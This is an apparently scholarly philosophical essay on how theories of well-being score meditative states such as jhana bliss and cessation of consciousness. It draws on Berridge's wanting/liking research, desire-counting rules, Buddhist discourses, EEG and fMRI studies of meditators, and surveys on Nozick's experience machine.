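The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's theory of reward may explain how someone can enjoy a state so much and pursue it so little. He argues that one brain system produces "wanting", which drives us to pursue a reward, and another produces "liking", which goes with enjoying it. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, notes that experimenters can make a subject pursue a reward without appreciating it, or appreciate it without pursuing it.

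Much of the evidence comes from rodents. Rats make rhythmic tongue movements when they taste something sweet, as human babies do, and Berridge treats these movements as a sign of liking. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved with food nearby. But they still made the same tongue movements when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice did, but showed no more signs of liking it.

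Drug addiction seems to resemble the case of the mice. As people keep taking a drug, they become more driven to seek it, while the pleasure stays the same or declines. Jhana, as Cammarata describes it, would be the reverse.

The distinction is still influential, but it doesn't correspond neatly to theories of welfare. Berridge says that this kind of "wanting" is not the kind we notice most in daily life, so a person could have little of it and still have a considered desire to meditate. He also thinks that liking can be unconscious, in which case a rat's tongue movements needn't show that the rat feels pleasure. Pallies thinks it is uncertain how the two systems relate to ordinary desire and pleasure.

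Berridge's theory also suggests a mundane explanation for the forgetting. "Wanting" tends to increase when we meet a cue for a reward, such as the smell of bread. Jhana has few such cues beyond a meditation cushion. If that is why Cammarata forgets it, a simple reminder should make a large difference.

### Other reasons to skip it

Effort may explain some of the behaviour. Alexander asks readers to imagine a town with unlimited free food that never makes them gain weight, plenty of sex, great shows and friends who are always happy to see them. He then asks how many minutes away it would have to be before they went less than once a week. If the answer is an hour, a fairly ordinary inconvenience can keep people from enormous pleasure. Concentrating after a day's work might feel like as much effort as an hour's drive. But effort better explains why someone decides against jhana on a given night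 than why he forgets about it, since few people would forget that the town existed.

Someone with a job and friends also has other things to do, and he may care about them for reasons unrelated to pleasure. This explains why he doesn't meditate during a meeting, but not why he spends an idle evening watching television instead of meditating. If jhana satisfies people the way food does, satiation could explain why they skip it for hours but not for weeks, since people who lose interest in food after a large meal are hungry again the next day.

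Or perhaps jhana isn't as good as Cammarata thinks. "Orders of magnitude" would literally mean at least a hundred times better than sex. If the bliss is closer to that of a hot bath, we need no special theory to explain why he forgets about it, because people forget about hot baths too. But Alexander also reports that Cammarata became less interested in casual sex because jhana was an easier way to get pleasure. If that is right, the pleasure is more than trivial, and it must motivate him to some extent, because it changed what he did.

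Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart by messaging experienced meditators at random times and offering twenty minutes of jhana instead of whatever they were doing. If the meditators usually accepted but rarely thought of it themselves, they would just need reminders. If they declined even when bored and free, it would be more likely that jhana takes too much effort or that they had overstated how good it is.

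### Actual, informed and whole-life preferences

A preference theorist doesn't have to infer a person's desires from her behaviour. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction is relevant to welfare. Pallies gives the example of someone with a strange disposition to turn on nearby radios, which doesn't seem to do him any good. The meditator may likewise switch on the television out of habit, though jhana appeals to her far more whenever she thinks of it. Heathwood's distinction then supports counting jhana towards her welfare, provided she can be attracted to it when she isn't thinking about it.

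Another option is to count informed preferences, those a person would have if she were rational and knew all the relevant facts. An informed version of the meditator would remember how good jhana is, so forgetting would no longer affect the score. But she might still choose a documentary over jhana because she wanted to learn something. On this view, the documentary would then be better for her, no matter how much less she enjoyed it.

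Whole-life preferences concern which life someone would rather have, not what she wants at a given moment. The meditator might prefer a life that includes some jhana every week to one without any, even if she rarely feels an urge to meditate. This version fits people who plan, but it works less well for a contented person who doesn't think about her life as a whole and has no such preference.

People may be unable to form an informed preference about an experience they have never had. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it as a human. You can't know what it would be like, and it would also change what you care about. Entering jhana for the first time probably teaches people something that no description could. Decades of practice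 may also change their values, as becoming a vampire would.

We could define a beginner's informed preference as whatever she would want after experiencing jhana. But if the training also changes her values, we would be consulting someone whose values differ from the beginner's. In Paul's vampire example, the vampires approve of being vampires, and a person who had refused might be just as glad that she stayed human. If each choice produces a person who approves of it, we can't use their approval to judge which choice was better. Paul suggests that people can choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may be a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't give us a welfare score for either life.

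### Insight or adaptation

People often stop wanting things they can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are probably sour. Philosophers call preferences like the fox's adaptive, and many distrust them as a guide to welfare. A monk who no longer wants money or a family may be like the fox, or he may have learned that these things matter less than he thought.

Dharmakīrti's view that harmful desires arise from ignorance gives a reason to call the loss of desires through meditation learning. According to Framarin and Harris, the errors he had in mind include believing that things last forever, that they are pleasant or that they belong to a self. His view is plausible for some desires. Someone who wants a promotion because he expects it to satisfy him permanently has made a mistake, and he should want it less once he sees this. But a mother can want to watch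 her daughter grow up without believing that either of them will live forever. If meditation removed that desire too, it would be hard to show that the change had corrected an error.

A meditator who could return to a well-paid job but doesn't want to is less like the fox than a monk who has no way back, because she could still have what she gave up. Whether her preference lasts after she stops practising is also a clue. If she has learned that a prize is disappointing, she should mostly remember it a year later, whereas a preference that depends on daily practice or a teacher's approval may fade. Neither clue is conclusive, because people can forget what they learn and habits can persist after their causes are gone.

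Calling a preference adaptive also leaves open whether satisfying it does any good. Suppose an injured climber can no longer climb and comes to love chess. Even if his new preference is adaptive, he seems better off with a chess partner than without one. Similarly, a monk who wants silence may benefit from getting it now even if he would have been better off never becoming a monk.

### How to count desires

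Once we know which preferences count, we still have to turn them into a number. Suppose that Ann has 20 desires, 15 of them satisfied, and Ben has only 3, all satisfied. If all the desires are equally strong, three simple rules give these scores:

| Rule | Ann | Ben | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires minus frustrated ones | 15 − 5 = 10 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Ann |
| Share of desires satisfied | 75% | 100% | Ben |
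| Frustrated desires only | −5 | 0 | Ben |

The rules also differ on whether to acquire new desires. Let *p* be the probability that a new desire will be satisfied. Under the first rule, the expected change in welfare is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so anyone can expect to gain from a desire that is more likely than not to be satisfied. Under the second, a person can expect to gain only if *p* is higher than the share of her existing desires that are satisfied. Ben can't gain, because all his desires are already satisfied. Under the third, the expected change is −(1 − *p*), so a new desire never benefits anyone.

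Suppose each of them could take up the piano, with a 60% chance of learning to play as well as they then wanted to. Under the first rule, both should expect to gain 0.2. Under the second, Ann's expected share falls from 75% to about 74%, and Ben's from 100% to 90%. Under the third, each should expect to lose 0.4. Most people would probably encourage Ben to try, at least if he would enjoy the lessons, and that counts against the second and third rules. But part of their reason may be the enjoyment itself, which none of the rules includes separately.

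The totals also depend on how strong the desires are. If each of Ben's desires is ten times as strong as each of Ann's, the first rule gives him 30 and puts him ahead. It isn't obvious how to count desires, either. Ann's wish for a holiday by the sea with her sister could be one desire or several. If we split each of her 15 satisfied desires in two and leave the frustrated ones alone, her net score rises from 10 to 25 and her share from 75% to 86%, although nothing in her life has changed.

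Ben might instead be depressed, and he would then get exactly the same scores as a contented meditator. Spaid, in *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*, observes that people with clinical depression want almost nothing and get most of the little they want, so preference theory appears to imply that they are relatively well off. Tully, in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, considers people so severely depressed that they no longer seem to want anything. Their lives are going terribly, but they have no frustrated desires to explain why.

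Preference theorists might reply that a depressed person still wants his friends and his work and has only lost the motivation to pursue them, so he has many frustrated desires, while the contented Ben doesn't. This seems right for someone who misses his old life, but it is less convincing for someone who has stopped caring about it. Yu (2025) argues in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that the objection has force only when depression removes all feeling, because otherwise people have feelings that the theory can draw on. Yu also argues that even those cases have a solution. If Yu is right, preference theory can survive the objection, but partly by considering how the person feels, which a simple count of desires leaves out.

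### Whether a satisfied desire is better than none

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) defends the third rule in the table, which Fehige calls antifrustrationism. Under this rule, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Satisfying an existing desire is still worth doing because it prevents frustration, much as paying off a debt is worth doing even though borrowing money and repaying it makes nobody richer.

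To make this plausible, Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to believe we have done her a favour. The example is less persuasive about desires in general, because Kate's new desire is pointless and we manufactured it. Introducing a friend to a sport that she comes to love also creates a desire and satisfies it, and that does seem like a favour.

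The main objection to antifrustrationism is that no life can score above zero. Contestabile (2014), in *Negative Preference Utilitarianism*, sets out two consequences that many people reject. A perfect life of one year is worth as much as a perfect life of a hundred, and a life with a single frustrated desire is worse for the person than never having existed. Even if Ann's 15 satisfied desires include a happy marriage and a career she loves, her life still scores −5.

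Antifrustrationism can still count death as bad for people who already exist. Ann wants to finish her novel, so dying tomorrow would frustrate that desire. But a newborn baby has no desires about the distant future, so the view gives little reason to think that an early painless death would be bad for the baby. The same applies to a meditator who no longer minds whether he lives another forty contented years. Some will see his indifference as an achievement, but it is harder to accept that those years would be worth nothing to him.

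Contestabile notes that Fehige claimed the Buddha as an ally, but thinks early Buddhists avoid the objection in a way Fehige can't. They believed that the end of desire leads to nirvana, a perfect state, whereas Fehige's view treats non-existence as merely neutral. Contestabile also distinguishes a living person without desires from the absence of any person. A meditator may experience the absence of desire as perfection. This is a good reason to distinguish her from someone who was never born, but it depends on her experience, and a rule that counts only frustrated preferences gives both a score of zero.

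### Desire theory in Buddhist and Hindu texts

Buddhist and Hindu writers often attack desire itself. The Buddhist poet Aśvaghoṣa, for example, compared feeding desires with pleasures to feeding a fire with wood. Framarin and Harris still find two ways to reconcile the texts with a desire theory of welfare.

The first option is to count only harmless motivations, such as the Buddha's compassion, which rest on knowledge. The Hindu philosopher Maṇḍanamiśra similarly said that someone seeking liberation acts from "mere wishing" instead of desire in the usual sense. Framarin and Harris defend calling this a desire theory, even though it gives no weight to what people normally call desires. They say the basic idea is that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, and "want" can cover harmless motivations too.

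On the second reading, getting anything you want is good in itself, but most desires do more harm than good. This resembles the hedonist reading that objects to sensual pleasures only for their effects. A preference theorist who accepted the second reading could still advise people to give up most of their desires.

The two readings can give very different scores. Suppose that only 3 of Ann's satisfied desires rest on knowledge, and that all her other desires, including the frustrated ones, rest on ignorance. On the first reading, she scores the same as Ben under every rule in the table, assuming that his desires rest on knowledge. On the second, all 20 of her desires count, and the harm they cause is weighed against the 15 that were satisfied. Framarin and Harris accept that, on the first reading, most of ordinary people's satisfied desires do them no good. This is a serious concession for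 anyone drawn to preference theory because it respects people's own aims.

Compassion creates a different difficulty. Someone who wants every being to be free of suffering has a desire that is constantly frustrated. On a simple desire theory, the Buddha's compassion would therefore make his own life go worse, even though it is one of the motivations the theory was supposed to count in his favor. If we counted only desires about one's own life, his compassion would neither help nor harm him, but our measure of his welfare would also leave out much of what he wanted.

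### Welfare from what we take pleasure in

Pallies defends what he calls hedonic subjectivism, the view that a person's attitude makes something good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares caused someone pleasure without her being aware of them, she wouldn't be taking pleasure in them.

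On this view, both the pleasure and the thing that pleases her are good for her, so the view isn't a form of hedonism. Pallies doesn't offer it as a complete theory of welfare. He leaves room for goods such as knowledge that might benefit people whatever their attitudes.

The view treats missing out differently from the rules in the table. Pallies describes three violinists at a party who never find out whether anyone is listening. One is new to performing and would be thrilled to have an audience, but expects to be ignored. Another takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. The third only wants to be paid. Pallies thinks having an audience is very good for the first, not having one is very bad for the second, and neither matters much to the third. If he is right, satisfied desires shouldn't always count as +1, nor frustrated ones as −1. Ann might lose nothing from some of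 her five frustrated desires, because she would have been delighted to get those things but doesn't mind going without.

Pallies also argues that an urge without any pleasure can't make its object good for a person. In his version of Parfit's drug case, the addict wears a device on his wrist that lets him take the drug as soon as the urge appears, and he gets no pleasure even from thinking about it. Pallies thinks the addict is no better off than someone with neither the urges nor the drug, which seems right.

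Bliss that nobody craves is the reverse of that case, and hedonic subjectivism handles it well. Pallies is confident that pleasure is good in itself, which would mean the meditator benefits from the bliss whether or not she craved it. If she is also disposed to take pleasure in the fact that she is in jhana, being in jhana is a further good for her. That disposition persists even when she forgets about jhana for weeks, so jhana can remain good for her during that time. If she isn't at all disposed to be displeased by going without it, she misses something good during those weeks, but its absence isn't bad for her.

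The view's implications are less clear if the bliss isn't about anything. A person in deep absorption may feel intense pleasure without thinking "I am in jhana" or representing anything else the pleasure could be about. Pallies suggests that pleasures may represent themselves, in which case she takes pleasure in her own pleasure, but he calls this highly speculative. If pleasures don't represent themselves, he would count pleasure as a good that doesn't depend on her attitudes. The bliss benefits her either way, but a scorer would have to avoid counting the same joy twice, once as a pleasure and again as something she takes pleasure in.

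The view is much less favourable to neutral equanimity. Pallies imagines a woman called Eva whose parents taught her that walking to work through the park is better than walking through the city. As an adult, she values these walks and believes they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them. A meditator who ranks the fourth jhana highest because her teachers did may be in the same position. If she takes pleasure in having reached it, Pallies can count it as good for her. If she never takes pleasure in it, her high opinion of the state doesn't make it good for her, and anyone who wants to count it needs another reason.

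## Deciding whether a gap in consciousness can be good for someone

A meditator in the fourth jhana can take pleasure in being there, but during cessation she can't take pleasure in anything, because by her own account she experiences nothing until it is over. Even so, some practitioners rank cessation above every jhana. Early Buddhists saw that this was an odd claim about a time without feeling, and two of their discourses try to defend it.

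### Happiness without feeling

In Aṅguttara Nikāya 9.34, Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, tells a group of monks that nirvana is happiness. A monk called Udāyī asks what happiness there could be where nobody feels anything. In Bodhi's translation (in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*), Sāriputta replies, "Just this, friend, is the happiness here, that nothing is felt here." Thanissaro's translation, *Unbinding*, has "pleasure" instead of "happiness". Udāyī had good reason to be puzzled, because both English words translate *sukha*, which is also the term for the pleasure of the early jhanas.

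Sāriputta defends his answer by going through the jhanas in order. If sensual thoughts intrude on someone in the first jhana, she feels them as an affliction, like a pain that interrupts a pleasure. In the second jhana, the thinking that belonged to the first would be an affliction, and in the third, the joy of the second would be too. The Buddha called affliction suffering, so each stage leaves behind something that would now count as suffering.

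The manuscripts differ about what counts as an affliction in the fourth jhana. In the printed editions, it is equanimity itself, which makes little sense because equanimity is what remains in that state. Bodhi prefers a reading from Burmese and Sinhala manuscripts, in which the affliction is "the pleasure connected with equanimity". On that reading, even a quiet pleasure would disturb someone in the fourth jhana.

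The argument is weakest at its last step, from the eighth jhana to cessation. Up through the eighth jhana, there is someone who could feel the intrusion and prefer to be without it, but in cessation there is no one to do so. A guest at a deafening party may be glad every time someone turns the music down, but it doesn't follow that she would like the party best in silence. Sāriputta also stops mentioning afflictions when he gets to cessation, and says instead that the meditator has "seen with wisdom" and destroyed her taints, the ingrained faults such as craving and ignorance. Perhaps the happiness he has in mind is freedom from these faults rather than the gap in consciousness.

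Majjhima Nikāya 59 opens with a dispute about neutral feeling. In Nyanaponika's translation on Access to Insight, a carpenter insists that the Buddha taught only two kinds of feeling and placed the neutral kind with "peaceful and sublime happiness". His opponent says there are three, which Ñāṇamoli and Bodhi's translation (*Bahuvedanīyasutta*, dhamma.gift) lists as pleasant, painful and neither. The Buddha accepts both ways of counting. He then describes a series of pleasures, each better than the last, from sensory pleasure through the jhanas to the cessation of perception and feeling. He expects other teachers to ask how cessation could be a pleasure, and answers that he doesn't reserve the word for pleasant feeling.

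The discourse extends the word "pleasure" to a gap in consciousness, which makes it harder to read as plain hedonism, since hedonists count only pleasure that a person feels. But using the word more broadly doesn't show that the gap is good for anyone.

### What the laboratory studies found

*Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of cessation. A brief cessation lasts from milliseconds to seconds and can happen unprompted in deep meditation. In extended cessation (*nirodha samāpatti*), the meditator decides beforehand how long it will last, up to a limit of seven days in traditional texts. Practitioners say that no noise or pain can wake them, and they report no dreams and no sense that time has passed.

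Laukkonen and colleagues define cessation as an absence of all experience with "a subsequent profound sense of clarity, openness, and vitality". Because this definition includes the after-effect, a gap that left someone groggy wouldn't count as a cessation. We therefore can't treat it as a discovery that cessations leave people clear-headed.

Most of the evidence on brief cessations comes from one man, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who had practised for about 23,000 hours. Researchers recorded electrical activity from his scalp over 29 sessions and analysed the 37 cessations he graded as clearest. An involuntary eye-blink marked the start of each. In one session he pressed a button after each of seven cessations, typically 3.6 seconds after the blink began, so the gaps were short.

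*Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis* (Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues, 2023) found that the meditator's alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) weakened from about 40 seconds before a cessation and was weakest just after it. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used the same recordings and found that this rhythm also became less coordinated across the brain, starting about 21 seconds before a cessation. Both analyses left out the gap itself because the blink had spoiled the signal. Berkovich-Ohana's earlier study of six cessations in two other meditators found more coordination in a faster rhythm during the gaps themselves, but muscle activity may explain that result.

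*Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events* (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026) is the latest of the three papers on Ingram's recordings and the only one to analyse brain activity during the gap. Cleaning the signal made this possible for 29 of the cessations. The researchers measured how strongly brain activity depends on its own recent past. Their measure averaged 0.86 just before the gap, 0.81 around its onset and 0.96 one to three seconds later. A high value doesn't show that experience has stopped, even though other researchers have found a similar rise under anaesthesia. Ingram's stayed high until about 24 seconds after onset, when he was presumably awake again.

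Ingram co-authored all three papers on his own brain and chairs a charity that has funded Sacchet's research programme. The comparison segments also came from the same meditation sessions as the cessations, so the two differ only in timing.

There is even less evidence on extended cessation. Guru Viking's podcast episode *Revealing Nirodha Samāpatti* names Delson Armstrong as the practitioner whom Laukkonen's team tested. According to the Bial Foundation's *Voluntarily turning off consciousness*, the preliminary data showed that alpha rhythm was less synchronised during cessation than during waking or napping, as also happens under the anaesthetics ketamine and propofol.

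Yang and colleagues then scanned three men for three 15-minute runs each, and compared extended cessation with the counting and memory tasks from their jhana study. Local synchrony was higher in visual areas and in parts of the brainstem that regulate the body. It was lower in the insula, which helps turn bodily signals into feelings, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In one of the men, some of these differences were reversed.

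All three said that they typically experience nothing during cessation, but two of them answered the questionnaire only after data collection had formally ended. Nobody can observe the absence of their own experience while it lasts. We would expect a blank in someone's memory if she had felt nothing, but also if she had felt something and her brain hadn't stored it. Lower activity in the hippocampus fits both explanations.

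Yang and colleagues think the visual areas stay active without producing experience because they no longer connect properly with areas involved in feeling and memory. They call this speculative, and accept that they would have to scan the same people in several meditative states to rule out a very deep absorption. The studies are therefore evidence that something unusual happens in the brain around a reported gap, but not yet that experience stops.

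### The experience requirement

If the reports are right and experience does stop, experientialists must say that nothing about the gap itself is good for the meditator. They hold that only experience can affect welfare, a claim philosophers call the experience requirement.

Van der Deijl supports this view with an argument from sentience, the capacity to feel. A theory of what welfare consists in should fit with an account of who can have it, and plausibly only sentient beings can. Nothing goes well or badly for a stone. But if achieving an aim is good for someone whether or not she ever feels the effects, it is hard to see why a thing with aims and no feelings couldn't benefit too. A theorist could restrict welfare to sentient beings, but she would then have to explain why a being must be able to feel in order to benefit from things that need not affect its feelings. Experientialists can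 explain the restriction easily, because they hold that all benefits are experiences.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but there may be other explanations. Only a member of a club can win its annual prize, but she can win it while asleep. Perhaps only sentient beings can care about anything, and some of what they care about happens outside their experience.

A meditator's welfare level during cessation also depends on what "sentient" means. If a sentient being is one that can feel, she is still sentient, because she will feel things again in fifteen minutes. She then has welfare, and the experientialist can say that its level is zero for now. If a sentient being must be feeling something at the moment, she is like the stone until she wakes, and her level is undefined. Knutsson leans towards treating the level as undefined for unconsciousness in general, which he says is not neutral and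 has no clear place on a hedonic scale.

If welfare is level multiplied by duration, scoring the gap 0 and leaving it out give the same total but different averages. A day with 16 waking hours at level 5 totals 80. Replacing one of those hours with cessation lowers the total to 75 either way, but the average falls to about 4.7 if we score the gap 0 and stays at 5 if we leave it out. If we leave it out, a person who spent 15 of the 16 hours in cessation would also average 5, which is a strange result. A score of 0 avoids this, but it makes seven days of cessation worth no more in themselves than three seconds.

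### Four ways to credit the gap

Preference theorists aside, people who value cessation usually give one of four reasons, and each has implications for other kinds of unconsciousness.

| Why cessation might be good | Anaesthesia | Dreamless sleep | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-effects | Good if the patient is better off later | Good if it refreshes | Not good |
| Relief from disturbance | Good | Good | Apparently good |
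| Insight or freedom | Good only if the patient learns something | Good only if the sleeper learns something | Not good, unless it ends rebirth |
| Awareness that the person forgets | Possibly good | Possibly good | Good only if awareness survives |

The after-effects of cessation are the easiest source of value to accept. The three men Yang and colleagues scanned said that cessation typically leaves them with vivid senses and a strong, lasting peace. If that raised a person's level by 1 point for the next 12 hours, cessation would be worth 12 points, more than the 9 we gave to an hour of bliss. By the same reasoning, a good night's sleep is valuable, while a painless death is worthless because there is no later experience for it to improve. This seems right.

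The difficulty is factual, since Laukkonen and colleagues say that the benefits of cessation are "yet to be tested". Two of the three men prepare for cessation with jhana and insight meditation, so the peace might come from the preparation. Researchers could check by asking the same people to prepare in the same way and stop just short of cessation. *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* (2026) raises the possibility that the benefit comes from a lasting change in how the brain processes thoughts about oneself, which cessation may trigger. If so, anything else that triggered the change would be just as good.

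Sāriputta's argument and Thisdell's ranking of cessation above all experience both depend on relief from disturbance. We normally feel the difference when a headache stops, but nobody can feel it during cessation. Thisdell told Knutsson that there is a "night and day difference" between experience and cessation, but he can only have compared the moments before and after the gap.

A defender can compare scores instead of appealing to felt relief. If the hour would otherwise have been at −4, replacing it with a gap at 0 makes the person 4 points better off. This is also a good reason to have an anaesthetic before surgery. But if every experience contains some disturbance, as Thisdell believes, any amount of unconsciousness is better than any amount of waking life, and we would all be best off dying in our sleep tonight.

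The best reply is that death also deprives us of things that matter for other reasons, such as seeing our children grow up. This is sensible, but anyone who says it is no longer measuring welfare by freedom from disturbance alone. They must also accept that a meditator who is unconscious for a week loses a week of those things.

Insight is a different sort of benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues describe meditators who value cessation because they watch the mind reassemble itself afterward. Two of the men in the scanner study report that thought returns first, then bodily sensation, then inner speech. If they learn something from this, they learn it after the gap, so the gap is useful only as a means. Surgical patients also regain consciousness after a gap, but they are usually too groggy to study the process. If one of them gained the same insight, it would be odd to value it less because a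 drug had caused the gap.

Freedom from craving may continue through the gap, as friendships continue while we sleep. Someone who rejects the experience requirement could say that this freedom is good for the meditator throughout. That depends on whether objective goods can benefit people who don't feel them. But she has the same freedom when she is awake, so this gives her no reason to prefer being unconscious. According to the traditional texts that Laukkonen and colleagues summarise, only people who are already at least partly enlightened can enter extended cessation at will, so for them it would be more a sign of freedom than a source of it. There is a better case that brief cessations are good for the meditator, because some Buddhists treat them as a step towards enlightenment.

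Finally, the meditator may be aware throughout and not remember it. In an editorial note to Essentia Foundation's *When even awareness stops* (2024), an interview with Laukkonen, the publisher thinks that his study shows only a loss of "meta-consciousness", roughly awareness of one's own experience. If so, the state would satisfy the experience requirement. Forgetting needn't reduce its value, since a hedonist also counts the two hours of forgotten pleasure in Gloor's example.

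But nobody knows whether such awareness would feel blissful, neutral or unpleasant. Waking up happy is weak evidence that it felt good, because people can wake up happy after a nightmare they have forgotten. Someone who seems to remember a peaceful awareness may have the timing wrong. All three men in the scanner study typically experience an awareness without any object as they come out of cessation, and a person could easily mistake that for part of the gap.

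Patients under anaesthesia might also have experiences that they forget, so anyone who gives cessation a high score for this reason needs to explain why anaesthesia doesn't get one too. The most promising explanation is that the brain behaves differently in the two states. Yang and colleagues found that some brain areas became more synchronised during cessation, whereas anaesthesia often suppresses activity across the whole brain. But they didn't scan the same men under an anaesthetic, and Laukkonen's team had earlier found a similarity between cessation and the effects of ketamine and propofol. Until there is evidence of how the gap feels, if it feels like anything, the most defensible score for it is 0, with any benefit counted in the hours that follow.

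## Deciding whether goods beyond experience belong in the function

Scoring cessation at 0 assumes that nothing can benefit a person while she feels nothing. If knowledge or friendship is good for people whether or not they feel the benefit, that assumption is wrong, and a lifetime of bliss might still be a poor life. The best-known argument for such goods is Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

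### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You wouldn't remember plugging in. He asked whether you should plug in for life.

If welfare depends only on experience, plugging into Nozick's experience machine seems to be the best thing you could do for yourself. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in the machine's tank is an "indeterminate blob" who is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a deeper reality.

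*The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins 2016) explains why Nozick's experience machine threatens more than hedonism. Critics of hedonism had usually argued that some kinds of consciousness other than pleasure are valuable. Freud, for instance, refused painkillers in his last illness so that he could think clearly. An experientialist can accept his choice by counting clear thought as a valuable experience. This reply doesn't work against Nozick, because the machine can supply clear thought too. It could presumably also supply equanimity.

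However, people can refuse the machine for reasons that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Hawkins would refuse because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. Her students often object that the machine might suit a homeless orphan with no prospects. She agrees that it might, but the experientialist has to show that no other life is better than life in the machine.

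### What people choose

Most people do refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven found that 71% turned down a short version of the offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers found that 84% turned down Nozick's original. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the terms of the story. Some people worry that the machine will break down, for example, although the story says it works perfectly.

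Philosophers aren't much better at this. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested whether philosophical training protects against such mistakes. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the other participants either ignored part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher objected that he couldn't ignore his husband and son.

Attachment to one's present life may also explain many refusals. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers describes a study in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap. Only about 10% did. People this reluctant to give up a mug would presumably also be reluctant to give up their whole lives.

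To test this, Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for his three versions, and the table compares them with Weijers's.

| Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| You are in reality and can enter the machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| You are in the machine and know nothing about your real life | 54% |
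| You are in the machine and are really in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are in the machine and are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| A stranger has spent half his life in the machine (Weijers) | about 45% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was by giving its result as 13%. That figure comes from the prison version, and many people who value reality would still not want to live in prison. Only 24 students answered each version, so the 54% and 50% results differ by one student.

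In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that attachment to the status quo and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. The reversed cases, in which a person starts in the machine, fit that explanation but don't show that reality has no value. Rowland points out that such a person may be attached to the machine. Hawkins adds that De Brigard's machine supplied an ordinary life with good and bad parts. Nozick asked about the best life a machine could give.

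Weijers's question about a stranger reduces the effect of attachment to the status quo, because the stranger has no single status quo and the person answering isn't giving anything up. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original. But this attachment explains only part of the change. Removing irrelevant details from the story raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the two worlds by a further 12.

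Even in the stranger's case, nearly half chose reality. This is some evidence that many people value it, though they may not value it as part of welfare.

Roger Crisp's version avoids the choice. In Hawkins's telling, Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists put her twin Polly into a machine at birth, and Polly's experiences match Molly's moment by moment. An experientialist has to say that the two lives went equally well, but many people think Molly's went better. In a study by Rowland, over 90% of participants comparing two equally pleasant lives preferred the real one, but they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, so the result is weak evidence.

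Hedonists have two replies to this version. First, Molly probably helped real people, so we may be judging her life morally better. Second, she has just as much pleasure as Polly, so preferring her life doesn't mean giving up any. Even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism has a reason to pick Molly's life in case hedonism is false. The second reply suggests a harder test, in which Molly's life is a little less pleasant than Polly's. People who still prefer it must think that something besides pleasure is worth giving up some pleasure for.

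When Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without giving them a false picture of the world. In that respect, it resembles meditation much more than the machine does.

### A hermit with no illusions

Suppose a woman enters absorption at twenty and stays in it until she dies at eighty, leaving it only to eat and sleep. She feels intense bliss throughout. She knows where she is and what she is doing, she chose this life freely, and nobody needs her help. She has no friends and has learned little except how to concentrate.

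Nozick's objection that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, applies much less to the hermit than to someone in the tank. The tank user only believes she is skiing, but the hermit is actually concentrating, which took her years to learn. However, if Ajahn Brahm is right that nobody can make a decision inside a deep jhana, she does very little from hour to hour. She also leaves almost nothing behind, which will bother anyone who thinks a good life includes some achievement.

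The complaint about being applies only in part to the hermit, who is patient and disciplined and so isn't a blob. It is harder to say whether she is generous or funny, because she never spends time with anyone. She might have a generous character that she never uses, but Aristotle thought that a person with an excellent soul who slept through her whole life would not be living well.

Contact with reality is more complicated, because the tank both deceives people and cuts them off from the world. The hermit is cut off but not deceived. In the fifth jhana she may perceive boundless space while sitting in a small hut, but she needn't believe the space is really there, just as we needn't believe a stick that looks bent in water is bent. Some contemplatives would say she is in closer contact with reality than the rest of us. Nozick himself cited traditional religious views as examples of views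 that value reality highly.

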